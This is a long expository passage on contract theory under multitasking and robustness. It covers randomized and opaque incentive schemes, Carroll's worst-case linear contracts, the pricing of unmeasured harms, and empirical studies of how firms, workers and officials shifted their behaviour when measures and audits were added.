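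With δ = 2, r = 4 and the best choice of β and k, the opaque scheme gives the principal a payoff of about 0.081 when one task costs the agent 10 percent more than the other. The best known contract gives her 0.066, and she would get 0.096 if she knew which task the agent found cheaper. When one task costs 50 percent more, the opaque scheme does worse, giving her about 0.039, while a menu that lets each type do only his cheaper task gives her 0.051.

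Ederer and colleagues prove that a known contract is always better if the principal knows which task the agent finds easier, if he isn't risk-averse enough to work on both, or if she cares too little about balance (δ no greater than m). Keeping him unsure is better when he only slightly prefers one task, when he is very risk-averse and the measures are precise, or when the measurement errors are small or highly correlated. In the limit, keeping him unsure does as well as if she knew how hard he finds each task, if she values balance enough.

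These comparisons cover only contracts that are linear once the result of the coin toss is known. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a complicated non-linear contract with no coin toss could give the agent the same incentives for less money, but they defend the coin toss as much easier to describe and understand.

Their scheme also needs less commitment than random audits do. The outcome is the same if the principal chooses the odds while the agent is working. If she picks the rates after seeing his results, he balances his effort even more, because the more he concentrates on one task, the less likely she is to pay the high rate for it.

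### Cheaper measurement and better balance

Choosing at random which task to check can reduce measurement costs without changing incentives. It can also change incentives, even when measurement is free. The three-task example, in which the contractor divides 12 crew-weeks among surface, base and drainage, shows the difference.

Suppose the council draws one task at random after the work is finished, measures only that task and triples its reward. As with the larger payments on audited jobs, a contractor who cares only about average income acts as he would if all three tasks were measured. He spends 4 weeks on each task, and the council pays for one measurement instead of three. He spreads his effort because the first weeks on each task add the most, not because he is averse to risk.

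Now suppose that each week on a task adds as much as the week before, and that a week on the surface adds 10 percent more than a week on any other task. If the council measures every task, the contractor spends all 12 weeks on the surface. If the council instead draws one task at random and pays triple for it, a contractor who cares only about average income still spends all 12 weeks on the surface, since he expects 13.2 units of pay from that plan and less from any other.

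A risk-averse contractor would face a two-thirds chance of earning nothing. If his relative risk aversion is 1 and he has no other income, he spends 4 weeks on each task regardless of the 10 percent advantage. In this case, the draw does better than measuring everything.

This agent is also too risk-averse for Sinclair-Desgagné's selective audits, which work only if the agent welcomes a gamble on the audited task. A council would need to know something about its contractors before choosing between the two designs.

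### Predicting the draw

Both designs work less well if the contractor can predict which task the council will check. In the opaque scheme with m = 1.1, β = 1, k = 0 and r = 4, suppose he learns there is a 60 percent chance that the council will check the task he finds easier. The gap between his efforts on the two tasks then grows from 0.02 to 0.13. Once that chance passes about 86 percent, he stops doing the other task.

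A leak does more harm when rewards are tripled. In the original three-task example, where the contractor gives unmeasured work a weight of 0.2, he spends 10.6 weeks on the surface and 0.7 on each of the other tasks if he knows that the council has drawn the surface. The total falls to 1.66, compared with 3.23 when the council openly measures only the surface at the normal reward. Even without a leak, if he correctly believes that the surface has an 80 percent chance of being drawn, he spends 8.6 weeks on it, almost exactly what he would spend under open measurement.

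Under selective audits, the contractor can tell from the surface result whether an audit will follow. This does no harm if he has to finish the ditches before he learns the result. But if he can wait, he will clear them only after a good result. In the example, 20 percent of carefully paved roads would miss the standard, and their ditches would stay blocked.

### Tasks that are never in the draw

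If the council has thought only of the surface and the base, it will pick one of the two at random to measure and double the reward. The contractor then neglects drainage about as much as he does when the council measures both, although the council pays for only one measurement.

Risk aversion doesn't give the contractor a reason to work on drainage either. He balances his effort between the surface and the base because his pay might depend on either one, but it will never depend on drainage. Bevan and Hood compared their proposal to an unseen exam, where students are safest covering the syllabus. Students have no such reason to study anything outside it.

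Opacity may even make some harmful tricks more attractive. The earth bank that floods the fields gives good results on both the road and the base, so it protects the contractor whichever is checked, just as balanced work would.

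## Worst-case guarantees when actions and harms are unknown

The council's contracts failed to prevent the earth bank that floods the fields because nobody at the council had listed building one among the things a contractor might do. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studies a principal who knows that her list of possible actions is incomplete and has no idea how likely the missing actions are. She judges each contract by its worst-case guarantee.

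### What a fixed share guarantees

In Carroll's model, an action consists of a cost c to the agent and a probability distribution over output y. The principal values output, which both sides can observe and which is never negative. Both sides are risk-neutral. The agent has limited liability, so his pay cannot be negative. The principal knows a set A₀ of actions available to the agent, who may also have others.

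Suppose she pays him a fixed share α of output. His average pay is at least as large as his pay minus his costs, because no action has a negative cost. Having more options cannot hurt him, so his pay minus his costs is at least V(A₀), the most he could earn from the actions she knows about. And each dollar he receives comes with (1 − α)/α dollars for her. Put together, these facts give

her average profit ≥ V(A₀)·(1 − α)/α

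Suppose a well-built road is worth 100 to the council and costs the contractor 16, and the council knows of no other way to do the job. (All amounts for this road are in thousands of dollars.) If the contract pays him 0.4 of the road's value, he can earn 40 − 16 = 24 from proper work. He will use another method only if it earns him at least 24, so the road must be worth at least 60 and the council keeps at least 36. The council could end up with barely more than 36, because he might have a free method that produces a road worth just over 60.

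A larger share gives him more reason to build a valuable road but leaves the council with less of the value. For a known action with average output E[y], the guarantee is

(1 − α)(E[y] − c/α) = E[y] + c − α·E[y] − c/α

The sum of the two subtracted terms is smallest when α = √(c/E[y]), and the guarantee is then (√E[y] − √c)². With E[y] = 100 and c = 16, the best share is 0.4 and the guarantee is (10 − 4)² = 36. The guarantee is 32.7 with a share of 0.3 and 34 with a share of 0.5.

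A principal who knows several actions should design the contract around the one with the largest √E[y] − √c, which need not be the one that creates the most value. Suppose the contractor could also patch the old road, which is worth 64 and costs him 1. Patching creates a surplus of 63 and proper work 84, but patching supports a guarantee of (8 − 1)² = 49. Costly methods are hard to protect because there is more for the agent to save by doing something else. (The examples below leave patching out.)

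If the council were sure that the contractor had no other options, it could offer him a share of 0.16, which just covers his costs, and keep 84. If he might have other options, that share guarantees the council nothing, because he makes no profit from proper work and would prefer any free method that produces a road worth something.

These results depend on limited liability. Without it, the council could charge the contractor 84 in advance and let him keep the full value of the road, so the council would have 84 whatever he did. The model also assumes that he gains from an action only through his pay. If an unknown action could bring him up to 20 besides his pay, say from selling the council's gravel, the best guarantee would fall to (10 − √36)² = 16. If it could bring him 84 or more, no contract would guarantee the council anything. Carroll says the model does not suit cases where the agent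 might steal all the output.

### Why other pay schemes do no better

A bonus can give the council a weaker guarantee than a share does. Suppose proper work produces a road worth 0, 100 or 200 with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent, and the council pays a bonus of 53.3 if the road is worth at least 100. Proper work then pays the contractor 40 on average and leaves him 24 after costs, just as a share of 0.4 did. But he might also have a method that costs him nothing and produces a road worth exactly 100 a little over 45 percent of the time and a worthless one otherwise. That method also earns him 24, but the road is worth 45 on average and the council keeps 21.

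Carroll's proof shows how to replace any contract of this kind with a linear one that guarantees the principal at least as much. On a graph of the original contract's pay against output, joining the points with straight lines encloses a region. Whatever action the agent takes, his average pay and average output give a point inside that region. He accepts only points high enough to match what he could earn from a known action. The worst of these for the principal lies on the region's edge. The new contract is a straight line that touches the region there and never passes below it.

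In the example, the line starts at zero and pays 53.3 for a road worth 100, a share of 0.533. Under both the bonus and this share, the council keeps at least 87.5 cents for each dollar the contractor receives. But the share pays him more for a road worth 200, so proper work now earns him 37.3 after costs. The council's guarantee rises from 21 to 0.875 × 37.3 = 32.7, and cutting the share to 0.4 raises it further, to 36. The best bonus of this type guarantees only about 21.7.

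If the line doesn't start at zero, it includes a fixed payment, which the principal can drop without changing what the agent does. Carroll also proves that only linear contracts are optimal if every known action, other than doing nothing, could produce any level of output.

### When an extra reading raises the guarantee

Carroll's Theorem 2 lets the contract depend on other observations as well, such as an inspector's reading of the base. The principal still doesn't know all the actions, but she knows a floor on their cost. This floor is a convex function b of the average output and the average value of every other observation, so she knows, for example, that nobody can get good readings for less than a certain amount. The best contract is then affine, meaning linear apart from a constant:

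w = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … + αₖzₖ + β

Here z₁ is output and the other z's are extra observations, which help only through what they imply about cost. If the council knows of no floor on cost, paying on the reading cannot raise its guarantee, because the contractor might be able to get a perfect reading for free. Under the informativeness principle, by contrast, the reading is worth paying on whenever it helps distinguish the actions the council has listed.

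Suppose proper work always gives a good reading, and the council knows that nobody can get one for less than 8. A share of about 0.295 plus a bonus of 5.6 for a good reading then guarantees the council 45.7, compared with 36 for the best share alone. If nobody can get a good reading for less than 16, the cost of proper work, the council can bring the guarantee as close to 84 as it likes.

Relying on a false floor gives a worse guarantee than assuming no floor. If the contractor can replace the core sample from the roadbed with a thicker one at no cost, the contract with the 5.6 bonus guarantees only 26.6.

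*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) compares Carroll's result with one in which the principal knows more. She knows every action, its cost and its average result, but not how results vary around the average. Linear contracts give the best guarantee there too. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) extends this result to several tasks with a signal for each. Linear contracts work here because average pay depends only on the average signals, which the principal knows. But that knowledge is a strong assumption, and it rules out swapped cores and earth banks, since both improve the readings without the effort that the readings are supposed to reflect.

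### Paying on someone else's results

The contractor might be able to fake his own reading, but he can't change a road that somebody else is building. Kambhampati relies on this to argue for linking the pay of independent agents. He calls it the anti-informativeness principle, because the informativeness principle would keep agents' pay separate when one agent's results reveal nothing about another's effort.

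In an example scaled from his, two contractors each build a road. Proper work costs a contractor 25 and always produces a sound road, worth 100 to the council. The best separate contract pays each contractor 50 for a sound road. The danger is that both have a free shortcut that produces a sound road half the time. The shortcut earns each contractor 25 on average, the same as proper work after its cost, and leaves the council 25 per road. Suppose instead that the council pays each contractor 50 only if both roads are sound. A contractor whose colleague works properly faces the same choice as before. But if both take the shortcut, both roads are sound only a quarter of the time, so the council pays an average of 12.5 per contractor and keeps 37.5 per road.

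The scheme looks better in this example than it would in general, because the example allows only one shortcut. When one contractor does poor work, the other earns less from success, so if worse methods are available he may be drawn to one, and so on. Kambhampati shows that a gentler link still helps. Each agent gets a share of his own output, and the share rises with the output of the others. If the numbers are chosen carefully, this never guarantees less than the best separate contracts, and it guarantees more unless the agents always settle on the behaviour that is worst for the principal.

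Making the agents compete does not have the same effect. With two agents who each either succeed or fail, Kambhampati proves that paying an agent more when the other fails gives no better worst-case guarantee than paying each only for their own result. If both take shortcuts, an agent who succeeds is more likely to do so while the other fails, so the principal pays more for a success when the work is bad.

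Kambhampati points to a company where 3,287 of 3,795 salespeople were paid partly based on group sales, although they worked alone. The company may have wanted protection against shortcuts it hadn't thought of, but peer pressure could explain the arrangement equally well.

### Drawing the share at random

Carroll's proof covers contracts without a random element. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that whenever the best linear contract has a positive share, the principal can do better by choosing at random between that share and a slightly smaller one.

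Suppose the council tosses a coin to offer the contractor a share of 0.4 or 0.3, and he sees which one he has before he starts work. A share of 0.3 offered alone guarantees the council 32.7, because he will abandon proper work for a free method that produces a road worth 47. At 0.4, the free method would have to produce a road worth 60. But if he has that method, he will also use it at a share of 0.3, since it pays him more than the one that produces a road worth 47. In the worst case, then, he builds a road worth 60 under either share. The council keeps 36 at a share of 0.4 and 42 at a share of 0.3, an average of 39.

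Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, find the best random contract. They first show that any random mixture of contracts does at least as well if a suitable linear contract replaces each one in it. The best mixture draws a share between zero and some maximum α*, and the probability that the share is at most α is

ln(1 − α)/ln(1 − α*)

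For the road, α* is about 0.51, the average share is 0.28, and the guarantee rises from 36 to about 49.1. The gain is proportionally larger when proper work costs nearly as much as it is worth. If proper work cost 81 instead of 16, the best fixed share would guarantee 1 and the best draw about 4.7. Kambhampati and colleagues prove that the ratio of the best draw's guarantee to the best fixed share's has no upper limit.

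Unlike the agent in the opaque two-task scheme, this agent is risk-neutral and must know the result of the draw before he acts. If he didn't know it, he would respond only to the average share.

The gain exists if the contractor's methods are settled when the council draws the share, as they are for a contractor who already knows every trick of his trade. It disappears if the worst case can adapt to the result, which might happen if the contractor looks for new tricks after seeing his share.

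### A harm that output does not reveal

So far, output has included everything the council cares about. But a road worth 100 to the people who drive on it can still flood the fields below. Carroll's paper does not model such harm, so the calculations that follow extend his formula and are not his results.

Suppose proper work does no harm, but an unknown action can cause average harm of anywhere from zero to H, on top of its effect on output. If a flood would cost 440 and has at most a one-in-ten chance, H is 44.

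If nobody measures the harm, pay can depend only on the road's value. In the worst case, the contractor uses the free method that produces a road worth 60 and does the full harm H, so the guarantee is 36 − H. No other contract based on the road's value can guarantee more, because the same harm could accompany the worst action under any contract. Hiring the contractor is therefore safe only if H is below 36.

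Now suppose the council measures the harm and pays on the road's value minus the harm. This net value can be as low as −H. Carroll notes that when the lowest output isn't zero, the best contract pays a share of the amount by which output exceeds its minimum. The council should therefore pay α(y − h + H), where h is the harm. Average output in the formula becomes 100 + H, and subtracting H again at the end gives a guarantee of

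(√(100 + H) − 4)² − H

| Largest possible harm H | Guarantee if unmeasured | Guarantee if measured and priced | Best share if priced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 36 | 0.40 |
| 21 | 15 | 28 | 0.36 |
| 44 | −8 | 20 | 0.33 |
| 69 | −33 | 12 | 0.31 |
| 96 | −60 | 4 | 0.29 |

The priced guarantee is positive as long as H is below 110.25. When H is 44, measuring the harm turns a possible loss of 8 into a guaranteed gain of 20.

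Measurement doesn't restore the full guarantee of 36 because the contractor can't pay for damage out of his own pocket. The council has to give him something to lose first, which is a third of H, or 14.7 when H is 44. It then deducts a third of any harm he does. He gets the 14.7 even if he builds nothing, as long as he floods nothing. If he had 17.6 of his own at stake, the council could restore its guarantee of 36 by paying him 40 percent of the road's value and charging him 40 percent of the harm.

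### Audits, several harms and missing bounds

The analysis so far ignores the cost of measuring. If a proper survey of the fields costs 20, like the audits in the earlier examples, surveying every job would use up the whole guarantee of 20. The council could instead survey one job in eight at random and multiply the harm-related part of the pay by eight on those jobs, as in the earlier scheme for the base. The contractor would then act as he would under full measurement, and the guarantee would be 20 − 20/8 = 17.5.

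This works only if he is risk-neutral and cannot predict the audits, and the council can pay a bonus of about 117 when a survey finds no harm. The survey must also detect any harm. If he can hide the damage, he could build a road worth 52 at no cost to himself, flood the fields and collect 32, the same as he would earn from proper work. The council would lose 24 before paying for any surveys. Without a price on harm, it could have limited its worst loss to 8.

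Suppose the road could also wash silt into a village's water supply, with an average harm of up to 30. If the council measures neither harm, its guarantee is 36 − 74 = −38. Pricing the flooding raises it to 20 − 30 = −10, and pricing both raises it to about 10.5. An unmeasured harm lowers the guarantee by its full bound, no matter how many other harms the council measures, as long as one action could cause them all.

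A shift from flooding to silt would not lower the guarantee, because the calculation already includes a loss of 30 from silt. But the shift could turn that possible loss into an actual one. A council that watched only its guarantee would see it improve from −38 to −10 and miss that loss.

The council has no number to subtract for an unforeseen harm. If it suspects that it has overlooked something, it could set aside an allowance, but unless it can put a limit on what it has overlooked, no allowance is large enough to give a guarantee. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026) studies a principal who suspects nothing. She wrongly believes that she knows every action, while the agent decides which ones to reveal. She chooses the contract that looks most profitable for the actions she has heard of, much like the council that offers a share of 0.16.

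The council can limit harms without naming each one. Kambhampati and colleagues note that their result extends to output with many aspects, as long as pay can depend on its total value to the principal. The broad liability for damage to neighbouring land described earlier is one way to do this, but the council would still need to know how large the damage could get.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

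A free method of building a road worth 60 sounds far-fetched. Carroll calls this an immediate criticism of his basic model, and he adds the cost floor partly to answer it. If the council knows that every method costs at least 10 percent of the value it produces, the best share falls from 0.4 to 0.33 and the guarantee rises from 36 to 49.5. He also shows that the results are the same if the principal fears that the agent may have just one unknown action, as long as it could be any action. They do not carry over if she is sure that unknown actions closely resemble the known ones.

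*Contracting with Unknown Technologies* (Antić 2021) assumes a limit on how bad the unknown actions can be. In its example, an investor funds a project that can earn 0, ½ or 1, and she needs an average return of 1/48. If the unknown actions could be anything, the best contract gives her 25 percent of the profit, and the entrepreneur chooses effort of 0.5 (the efficient level is 1). If she knows that the chance of zero profit is at most 5/6, a debt of 1/8 is better, and effort rises to 0.6. With no unknown actions, effort could reach 0.93 under a contract that gives her nothing when profit is highest. A little knowledge about the worst case can therefore change the form of the best contract, here from a profit share to debt, as well as its terms.

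Antic and Georgiadis (2022), in *Robust Contracts*, consider a principal who knows how agents responded to contracts she has tried but not what their actions cost them. If she has tried only one contract, no other contract guarantees her more. Suppose a share of 0.4 has always produced roads worth 100 on average. The contractor evidently has no option that pays him more at that share, so the council can count on keeping 60. If it cut the share to 0.39, he might do nothing, because his costs could be 39.5 and he would be paid only 39.

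Antic and Georgiadis tested their method on data from an experiment with seven pay schemes. For each of the 127 possible sets of schemes a principal might have tried, the most profitable scheme in the set had a better guarantee than any new contract. This result is reassuring about effort, but it assumes that the agent's options stay the same. It also does not account for unrecorded harm, such as the flooding of a field that any of the roads worth 100 might have caused.

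The council also loses by being cautious if its fears turn out to be groundless. If the contractor has only the proper method, a share of 0.4 leaves the council 60, when it could have had 84. The review *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports that when the principal knows all the actions, the amount by which linear contracts can fall short of the best contract grows in proportion to the number of actions. Carroll warns against using his result to justify linear contracts in models where the principal knows everything.

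The council gives up even more when it uses the guarantee to decide whether to hire at all. With an unmeasured harm of 44, the guarantee is −8, so a council that relied on it would turn the contractor down. But if the council thinks there is a 95 percent chance that he has only the proper method, it can expect at least 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 8 = 56.6 from hiring him. Not hiring is the better choice only if the council puts the chance of the worst case above 88 percent.

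That argument depends on the 95 percent being accurate. The council can estimate the chance of a hard frost from weather records, but it has no records of methods it has never heard of. The contract also affects which methods contractors use, whereas it has no effect on frost. A contractor who finds a harmful method will use it whenever it pays him more, and others can copy him, so a method that was rare when the council made its estimate may be common a few contracts later.

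## What happened when governments and firms added measures and audits

The council has no record of how contractors react when it adds a measure or an audit, but researchers have recorded such reactions elsewhere. They have compared tax returns before and after a warning letter, hired factory inspectors in secret, and used satellites to check the air on days when the official monitors were off. In most cases, agents did better on whatever the principal had begun to check, but the amount of the problem that moved somewhere else varied widely.

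### Tax notices in Ecuador

Firms in Ecuador pay tax on profit, which is revenue minus costs. The tax authority could estimate part of a firm's revenue from outside records, such as customers' purchase reports, credit card sales and customs data, but for years it made little use of them. In 2011 and 2012, it sent almost 8,000 notices to firms that had reported less revenue than those records showed, and asked them to file corrected returns. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) compares the returns filed before and after the notices.

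The notices concerned years that had already ended, so firms could change only what they reported, not what they had bought or sold. In each of the three rounds, between 11 and 19 percent of firms filed a correction. Some notices sent by email never arrived. The authority also had little power over firms that ignored a notice, because it could prosecute only if it had delivered the notice in person.

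In two of the rounds, the notice stated how much revenue the authority had found. More than a third of the firms that filed corrections then reported exactly that amount. Firms that raised their reported revenue added an average of 93 cents for each dollar of the gap between their original report and the authority's figure, compared with 36 cents in the round where the notice gave no figure.

The firms also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. They most often changed "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to verify. At these rates, a firm with $100,000 of missing revenue would report $93,000 more revenue and about $89,000 more costs, leaving less than $4,000 of extra profit to tax. If the firms that filed corrections in the two rounds with figures had reported all the missing revenue and changed nothing else, they would have owed about $23 million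 more. All the notices together brought in about $2 million.

Carrillo and colleagues could not tell how many of the added costs were false, because that would have required a full audit of each firm. Some may have been real, since a firm that hid revenue also had a reason to hide real costs. The authority considered profit rates when it chose firms to audit, and a firm reporting $10,000 of profit looks less suspicious if its reported revenue is $50,000 than if it is $1 million.

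Forgetfulness is a less likely explanation. Of the firms that raised their reported revenue, 38 percent had originally reported no revenue. Reported costs also tracked revenue closely, even when the corrections were hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the costs were probably fake. Either way, the authority had corrected the firms' reported revenue without getting much closer to their true profits.

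### Bonuses for speed in Chinese factories

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015), Hong, Hossain and colleagues studied 126 workers at five firms in Fujian that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The firms counted what each worker produced, but checked the quality of at most 5 percent of products and did not record who had made those. The researchers hired inspectors to examine every product without the workers' knowledge.

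After a period of normal work, each worker spent one round with a bonus for every unit above an hourly target and another with only a letter of encouragement. Half the workers got the bonus first. Compared with the letter, the bonus raised output by 16 percent and the defect rate by 72 percent.

But defects were rare to begin with. On average, workers made 12 out of every 1,000 possible mistakes in the round with the letter and 16 in the round with the bonus. The 72 percent comes from proportional changes in each worker's own rate, so going from almost no defects to a few counts as a large increase. If there is one possible mistake per product, a firm that used to get 1,000 products with 12 defects would get 1,162 with about 19. Hong and colleagues also find that output rose even after subtracting defects.

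That doesn't show whether the bonus, which added about 40 percent to base pay, was worth paying. The researchers did not set out to test its profitability. Seven additional defects might also matter more to an alarm maker than to a clock maker.

Quality clearly fell only among workers who normally earned a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 29 percent and their defect rate by 97 percent. Workers who already earned a piece rate produced only about 4 percent more, with no statistically significant change in defects. Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already close to their limit. The two groups worked in different factories, though, so other differences may have contributed.

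The researchers chose tasks whose quality managers barely checked, so the experiment shows what can happen under those conditions. Two of the researchers, Tanjim Hossain and John List, had run an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, using tasks where managers could observe quality. They found no sign that workers gave up quality for speed.

### Public ratings of nursing homes

In 2002, the US government began publishing scores for some aspects of nursing home care through the Nursing Home Quality Initiative. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that the published scores improved while unpublished measures of quality got worse. Homes did not appear to cut the resources they put into care, which suggests that they moved effort from unscored to scored care. A companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, found the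 same pattern in nonprofit homes, despite their charitable mission.

In *Impact of Public Reporting on Unreported Quality of Care* (2009), Werner and colleagues studied nursing home patients recovering after a hospital stay. Aspects of care without published scores improved overall, most of all in homes with high published scores. In homes with low published scores, they stayed the same or got worse.

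Studies disagree even about the gain in the published measures. *Does Information Matter?* compares states that got the ratings at different times and finds that the ratings generally had no relation to quality or to how many patients a home attracted, although homes with more competition improved more. Lu, by contrast, found that demand responded to the published scores.

These findings may be compatible, since the researchers used different comparisons and measures of care. A home that hires a better head nurse may improve everything, while one that tells its existing staff to concentrate on the scores may improve only those. The average effect across all homes would then depend on how many did each. It is also hard to tell better care from better paperwork, because the homes' own staff fill in the assessments behind the published scores.

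### Guaranteed audits of village roads

In Olken's experiment in Indonesia, some villages learned before building a road that the government was certain to audit it. Missing spending in those villages was 19.2 percent of the reported cost, compared with 27.7 percent in villages that faced the usual small chance of an audit. The estimated reduction ranges from about 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the method, and the smallest estimate is not statistically significant.

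The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors did on site, since villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than villages they visited only afterwards. Officials had mostly cheated by claiming more materials and labour than they used, while reporting prices accurately, and the improvement came from a fall in this overclaiming.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain, because deterrence also depends on the chance of proving theft, which was still low. Auditors reported a problem in 90 percent of villages, usually something procedural such as missing receipts, but rarely had enough evidence to prosecute anyone. Audits worked best where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose. Missing spending there fell to about 6 percent.

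The auditors looked at the accounts and the road but not at who got the jobs, which Olken asked about in a household survey. About 30 percent of households had someone working for pay on the project. Audits raised the chance of having such a job by about 8 percentage points for relatives of village officials and about 14 for relatives of the project head.

The audits had no clear effect on the hiring of villagers with many social ties. If officials had hired relatives because they trusted them to do good work, they might also have turned to these villagers. Relatives of officials were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs, which suggests favouritism but does not prove it.

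In another part of the experiment, Olken sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained how they had spent the money. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, but missing materials did not fall and may have risen slightly. Since materials made up most of the cost, the total amount missing hardly changed. Workers had a personal reason to ask about their wages but less reason to ask about materials, because better gravel would benefit everyone only a little.

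Audits may also have displaced some of the villagers' own monitoring. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption: Can Top-down Monitoring Crowd-Out Grassroots Participation?* They found that encouraging villagers to take part greatly reduced missing spending in villages without a guaranteed audit, but had no effect in villages with one.

Olken estimates that each audit cost $335, or about $500 including villagers' time and the economic cost of raising taxes. The benefits exceeded the costs by about $245 per village, mainly because better roads last longer. This calculation leaves out the jobs for relatives, so the audits were worthwhile unless the extra family hiring cost a typical village more than $245. It also leaves out any change in corruption above the village level, which Olken did not measure.

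### Audits that discouraged auctions in Chile

Chile's national comptroller audits public bodies, such as hospitals and ministries, to check that they follow purchasing rules. The government wanted these bodies to use more auctions, in which any qualified firm can bid, and fewer direct contracts, in which officials choose the supplier. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023), in *Distortion by Audit*, found that audits led them to use fewer auctions and more direct contracts.

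The comptroller used a secret score to help decide which bodies to audit. Bodies just above certain cut-offs were similar to those just below but 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited. After crossing a cut-off, bodies put 7 to 9 percentage points less of their spending through auctions and 6 to 8 points more through direct contracts. Officials justified more than half of the extra direct contracts as emergencies, which are hard to disprove afterwards.

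To find out why, Gerardino and colleagues persuaded the comptroller to record what auditors did in 105 more contracts. Auditors made about 51 checks and found about 4.5 infractions on the average auction, compared with about 19 checks and 1.8 infractions on the average direct contract. Both work out to roughly one infraction for every 11 checks, so officials were no more careless in auctions, where auditors had more to examine. An auction was also twice as likely to lead to a formal investigation.

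Officials wanted to avoid these infractions even though few led to legal penalties. In a survey of 213 procurement officers, 73 percent considered the consequences at least as bad as losing 5 percent of their salary. Many mentioned damage to their careers or reprimands from a supervisor.

The move away from auctions made new suppliers, large firms and firms from other regions less likely to win contracts. Prices rose by 10 to 15 percent in one group of products, but the comparison covered only products with clear units, such as litres or kilograms, that had a larger move away from auctions. All products with clear units made up just 2.2 percent of spending. The researchers also could not rule out differences in quality. Other research they cite finds that giving officials more discretion can sometimes improve both price and quality.

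Scaling up the results would suggest that a single audit lowered the auction share by 38 to 49 percentage points, but Gerardino and colleagues warn that this estimate is unreliable because crossing a cut-off changed the chance of an audit by so little. The effect also shrank by about half in the second year. They did not measure whether audited bodies went on to break fewer rules, so the study does not show whether any such gain made up for the loss of competition.

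Auditors might avoid the problem by checking a random 19 of the steps in each auction, because they would then find about as many infractions as in a direct contract. Gerardino and colleagues suggest sampling steps this way and examining more closely the reasons officials give for avoiding an auction. The comptroller could also audit direct contracts more often or punish their overuse more severely.

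### Air pollution on unmonitored days

The US Environmental Protection Agency lets many local sites measure particle pollution only once every six days. An older estimate put the cost of this schedule at about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily measurement. The agency publishes the monitoring dates a year in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around 1,193 of these sites on monitored and unmonitored days.

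Pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Zou found no such gap around sites that measured every day, or around monitors for pollutants without a legal limit. When a site closed, the gap disappeared because pollution rose on the days the site would have measured.

This last result suggests that people reduced pollution on monitored days and then went back to normal, rather than moving it to other days. The schedule therefore made the air slightly cleaner one day in six, but it also made the official record understate pollution.

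The gap in pollution between unmonitored and monitored days was largest, at more than 7 percent, when a county's fine-particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. If a county averaged 14.5 on monitored days and the gap stayed at 7 percent all year, it would average about 15.5 on the other days and 15.3 overall, so it would break the limit while appearing to meet it.

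Local governments probably played some part, since a county that breaks the limit faces expensive restrictions. They can issue public warnings to ask people to drive less and save energy, and they were about 10 percent more likely to start one on a monitored day. But that increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou examined. The satellite passes over once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning, and takes readings for squares ten kilometres wide, so its data can't show which factories or drivers cut back.

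Sites that measured every third day had a statistically insignificant gap of less than 0.3 percent. More frequent checks may therefore solve much of the problem, if the monitors stay on. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tended to shut down when local governments expected bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas.

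The people who run the monitors can also be influenced. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines Chinese cities that award contracts to the firms operating their pollution monitoring stations. Air pollution readings dropped noticeably around the time a city signed such a contract. If those readings were false, this was tampering, like the contractor's swapped core.

### Why some problems moved more than others

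Firms shifted their misreporting most completely in Ecuador, where doing so was easiest. A firm only had to enter a larger cost on another line of the same form. Because profit is revenue minus costs, each dollar of false costs could cancel a dollar of honestly reported revenue. Carrillo and colleagues suggest allowing firms to deduct only costs that are easy to verify, which would prevent this offsetting but also tax some firms on real expenses.

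When audits increased in Indonesian villages, officials hired more relatives, but theft still fell by roughly 30 percent. Hiring relatives was a poor substitute for stealing because a job for a cousin is worth less to a corrupt official than cash, and officials had only so many jobs to give out.

Whether effort shifts from unmeasured to measured tasks also depends on whether the tasks compete for the same input. They do in the multitask model, as when a factory worker who hurries has less attention left for quality. But cutting pollution on a monitored day doesn't require polluting more on an unmonitored one. Some inputs even help several tasks at once. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in Kenya and India in which paying teachers for results raised the rewarded scores without harming the unrewarded ones, perhaps because much of what makes a good lesson helps with both.

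People may keep doing an unpaid task well if others can see how well they do it. When the *Journal of Public Economics* paid referees to meet a deadline, they worked faster and gave the editor recommendations that were just as good. But their reports to the authors, who did not know the referees' names, became slightly shorter. Visibility may also explain why the factory workers kept up quality when their managers could see it.

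A predictable schedule is a problem only if the agent can improve its behavior temporarily. Villagers in Indonesia knew that an audit was coming, but they could not thicken a thin road just for the audit. Polluters can cut back for a day, so the published calendar made it possible for them to do so only on scheduled days. By the same reasoning, the council could announce inspections of the road's base without doing much harm, but announcing inspections of the ditches would do more.

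Audits in Chile were predictable in a different way. Officials knew that auditors would ask more questions about an auction than about a direct contract, even if they did not know when the next audit would come or which contracts it would cover. Choosing contracts at random would not have removed that difference.

### Shifts that nobody measured

Researchers can detect a shift in gaming only if they measure what it shifted to. Olken knew about the jobs for relatives because his survey included questions about family ties. Without the secret inspectors, the factory bonus would have looked like a simple success. The monitors that Zou studied could not have revealed the gap by themselves, because they were off on the days needed for comparison.

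A finding of no shift therefore applies only to the dimensions that researchers measured. Suppose that 50 of 100 new audit programmes shift a problem into one of ten other dimensions, all equally likely, and that researchers measure two of the ten each time. They will find 10 shifts and miss 40. Of the 90 programmes with no observed shift, 44 percent will have had one.

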